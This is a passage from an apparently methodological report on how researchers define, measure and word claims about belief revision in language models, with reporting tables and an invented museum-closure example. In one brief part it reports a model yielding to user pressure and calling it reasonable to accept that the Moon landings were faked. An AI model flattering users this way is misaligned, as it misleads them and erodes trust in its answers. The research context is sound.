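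Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, gives a similar reason for using less loaded words. People usually think of beliefs as mental states, so attributing them to an AI system implies that it has a mind. It is less controversial to say that the system has goals, probabilities and models of the world. Chalmers groups these with ordinary beliefs and desires as "generalized propositional attitudes". He also mentions that Schwitzgebel writes "belief" with an asterisk to set aside questions about consciousness.

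Chalmers thinks that even a description in neutral vocabulary should specify both the claim and the system's attitude to it. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active in a network, the network could be representing either "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Similarly, a researcher who finds "museum" and "closed" active doesn't yet know whether the model accepts that the museum is closed, denies it or is only supposing it.

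These substitutes have the drawback of requiring very little of a system. Chalmers thinks even a thermostat plausibly has representations and goals in his generalized sense. Researchers who attribute a quasi-belief to a system therefore need to describe the behaviour that supports it, or readers won't know whether the system is much more sophisticated than a thermostat.

The prefix "quasi-" is also easy to misread. The announcement of a lecture Chalmers was due to give in May 2026 describes chatbots as "at least quasi-agents", which allows that they may be more. A reader who misses the "at least" could conclude that researchers have found that models have only imitation beliefs. A one-sentence definition would prevent this, and plain "belief" needs a definition too.

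Using the term "quasi-belief" doesn't settle whether a revision occurred. A researcher who attributes one quasi-belief before the notice and another after it still has to show that the same subject had both and that the evidence caused the change.

### Defining "belief" for a study

Many researchers keep the word "belief" and define it, as physicists did with "work". Physics students soon accept that someone who holds a heavy box still for an hour does no work on it. A functional definition, which defines belief by what it does, connects a study to earlier research and shows readers which tests matter. But unlike physicists, who share one definition of work, researchers who study language models define belief in several ways.

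*Belief Revision* equates a model's belief with its output, but also describes a belief as what a system currently considers true, given the context. The two can differ, since a model playing a role may produce sentences that it doesn't treat as true anywhere else. The paper calls the models "incapable of revising their prior beliefs", but their poor results on Belief-R support only a claim about output. Poor scores don't establish inability because a test may be badly suited to revealing an ability that a system has, as van Dijk and colleagues point out.

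Sokol and colleagues word their claims more carefully. They define an *endorsement* as an output that presents a claim as true, and say this definition doesn't assume the intentions or knowledge behind a human assertion. A *suspension of judgment* is an output that explicitly withholds endorsement from both a claim and its negation. An output that disclaims certainty but still affirms the claim doesn't count as a suspension of judgment.

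These definitions let readers check borderline cases. In one conversation, a model called it "reasonable" to accept the user's claim that the Moon landings were fake, but didn't directly assert the claim. Readers can ask whether that output presents the claim as true.

Sokol and colleagues conclude that their results count against treating the five claims as core beliefs under the conditions they tested. They explicitly don't conclude that models have no core beliefs. But their title, *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, is a much broader question, and many people will read only the title. They also call giving in "capitulation", which makes it sound as if the model lost a fight. "Withdrew its endorsement" would avoid that suggestion.

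Smolin and Wilder define belief by its usefulness for prediction, and conclude that, at least in the settings they tested, it is a useful abstraction for predicting what highly capable models do. A reader can therefore infer a number from some of a model's answers and use it to predict the model's other decisions about the same case, but cannot assume that the model stores this number anywhere. When Smolin and Wilder write that models' beliefs "evolve meaningfully" as they reason, they mean beliefs inferred from answers. A reader who saw only that sentence could easily think Smolin and Wilder had observed a belief changing inside the network.

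*Belief Revision* concludes that models struggle to revise beliefs, while Smolin and Wilder conclude that the best models are usefully described as having beliefs. These conclusions don't contradict each other, because the two papers use different definitions. Readers could see this at once if each abstract included the paper's definition.

### Using "belief" literally

Some philosophers see no need for a special sense of "belief". Cappelen and Dever infer that chatbots have beliefs from the fact that they answer questions. Goldstein and Lederman infer this from how well attributing beliefs and desires to chatbots predicts what they do. If Goldstein and Lederman are right, Smolin and Wilder's results are evidence of actual belief, and researchers need not write "as if".

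Using "belief" literally is simple, and it makes experiments on models directly relevant to theories of belief. Defenders of literal use can point out that people report that a voter changed her mind without first settling what belief is. This works because the main theories almost always agree about a voter, whose internal representations, dispositions and behaviour go together. The theories may disagree about a model. For example, Goldstein and Levinstein find robust internal representations in language models but leave open whether models have stable dispositions to act. Readers therefore learn less than they may think from a literal claim that doesn't name a theory of belief.

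*Fictionalism about Chatbots* (Mallory, 2023) treats talk about chatbots as a kind of make-believe. On this approach, "the model believes that the museum is closed" can be the right thing to say within the make-believe without being literally true. One researcher could therefore publish that sentence as a literal claim, and another could publish it as part of the make-believe.

A functional definition of "belief" is the best default for most experimental papers. It lets authors describe regularities that they would miss if they avoided mental terms, and readers don't have to accept a particular theory of mind. "Quasi-belief" works equally well and is safer when readers are likely to take "belief" literally. Authors who prefer the literal sense should say which theory they rely on.

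### What to report

Readers also need to know what the experimenter did. The scheme below is this report's own, based on the policies above and on the difficulties of interpreting past experiments.

| What to state | Museum example |
|---|---|
| Entity tested | A virtual instance in each conversation, with the same model throughout |
| Store that carried the information | The transcript, which included the first answer; the cache stayed in place |
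| Readout | A yes-or-no answer, a stated probability and a travel plan |
| Control for repeated sampling | 200 conversations with the closure notice and 200 with an irrelevant notice of the same length, using five wordings of the question |
| Rival explanations tested | Agreement with the user, role-play and reaction to wording |
| How long the change lasted | Through ten questions on other topics, but not into a new chat |

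Researchers should specify which entity their claim is about, because "the model" can refer to several things. Keeling and Street attribute beliefs to a character that emerges in the conversation, while others may mean the weights. If researchers report that each conversation had its own instance and that the weights never changed, readers with either view can work out what the result means.

The readout matters because different ones can give different answers. Smolin and Wilder discuss a model that gives an event a probability of 60% but turns down a bet on it at 2 to 1. Such a bet wins $2 if the event happens and loses $1 if it doesn't, so for a probability p the expected gain is

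2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1

The bet's expected value is positive whenever p is above one third. An experimenter who only asked for a probability would report a credence of 0.6, while one who only offered the bet might conclude that the credence was below one third. Neither should write simply that "the model's credence was" 0.6 or below one third.

A control for repeated sampling is necessary because answers also vary by chance. Suppose that a model answers "open" 88% of the time when there is no notice. If an experimenter asks the question once in each of two separate chats, the probability that the answers differ is

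2 × 0.88 × 0.12 ≈ 0.21

About a fifth of such pairs would look like a change of answer even though the model had received nothing new. Van Dijk and colleagues recommend giving a model the same item many times, as psychologists give it to many people, and also paraphrasing it. Paraphrasing matters because even 200 answers to one wording are little evidence of how the model would respond to another.

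The control conversations should also include the first answer, since Gemma changed its answers less often when they were visible in the conversation. If the experimenter used fresh chats as the control, they would also differ from the museum conversation by lacking that answer.

Researchers should state how long a belief revision lasted, because readers tend to assume it is permanent. For example, "The model now knows that the museum is closed on Mondays" would mislead someone who opened a new chat the next day.

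### Six claims and the evidence they need

The next table applies the scheme to six claims about the museum conversation, ordered from weakest to strongest. Each claim generally needs the evidence for the ones above it as well as its own.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Better wording if the evidence is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The model changed its answer | Many conversations with the notice and many matching ones without it | "The model gave two different answers when we asked twice" |
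| The model responded to the evidence | The answer follows what the notice says, and irrelevant or confirming notices leave it at "open" | "The model's answer changed after it received the notice" |
| The model's credence fell | Stated probabilities, token probabilities or bets that move together | "The probability that the model stated fell from 0.80 to 0.20" |
| The model revised a belief, in a functional sense | Answers, plans and inferences change together, and tests count against flattery and role-play | "The model changed its answer in response to the notice; we did not test its plans" |
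| The model revised a belief it had stored | Changing the stored results of the first answer, with the text held fixed, alters how the model responds to weak evidence | "The model may have changed a stored belief or formed a new judgement from the text" |
| The model changed its mind | A defended theory on which the model has a mind, and reasons to think that one subject held both beliefs | "The model revised a belief, in the functional sense defined above" |

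A study of internal activity still needs to cover the behavioural rows. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* argues that researchers can't identify a model's beliefs from its internal representations alone. The most direct evidence for a stored belief might come from what Chalmers calls *thought logging*, which would record a system's most relevant beliefs, goals and other attitudes over time. A log of the museum conversation could show whether the belief that the museum was open was still stored when the notice arrived. Chalmers describes thought logging as a long-term project, so for now researchers have to rely on interventions.

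Philosophers will disagree most about the last row. Cappelen and Dever would probably accept "changed its mind" on the evidence in the first few rows, while someone who thinks only conscious beings have beliefs would reject it even if every test succeeded. Further measurements of the museum conversation would not settle their dispute. The phrase adds no information about the experiment beyond the functional claim and can lead readers to assume much more, so most papers should leave it out.

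Researchers should be equally careful with negative claims. To say that a model cannot revise its beliefs, they need to show that it fails across different wordings, kinds of evidence and ways of measuring its beliefs, including when it can reason in writing first. If they have tested only one set of questions, they should write that the model often failed to change its answer on those questions.

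### Wording the museum result

Suppose the experimenter followed the design in the first table. With invented figures, the main sentence of the abstract could read:

> In 200 conversations, Model M said that a museum opens on Mondays. A notice that the museum was closed on Mondays then led it to answer "closed" in 184 of them and to move a planned Monday visit in 176. With an irrelevant notice, the counts were 5 and 3 out of 200. We call this belief revision in the functional sense that the model's answers and plans changed together to fit the evidence.

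The limitations section could then say:

> Because the first answer stayed in the transcript, we cannot tell whether the model revised a belief it had kept or formed a new judgement from the whole text. The change in its answer did not carry over to new chats, and we tested only one model and one kind of evidence.

If the experimenter had recorded only the model's answers, the abstract should report that the notice changed the answer, without mentioning plans or belief revision.
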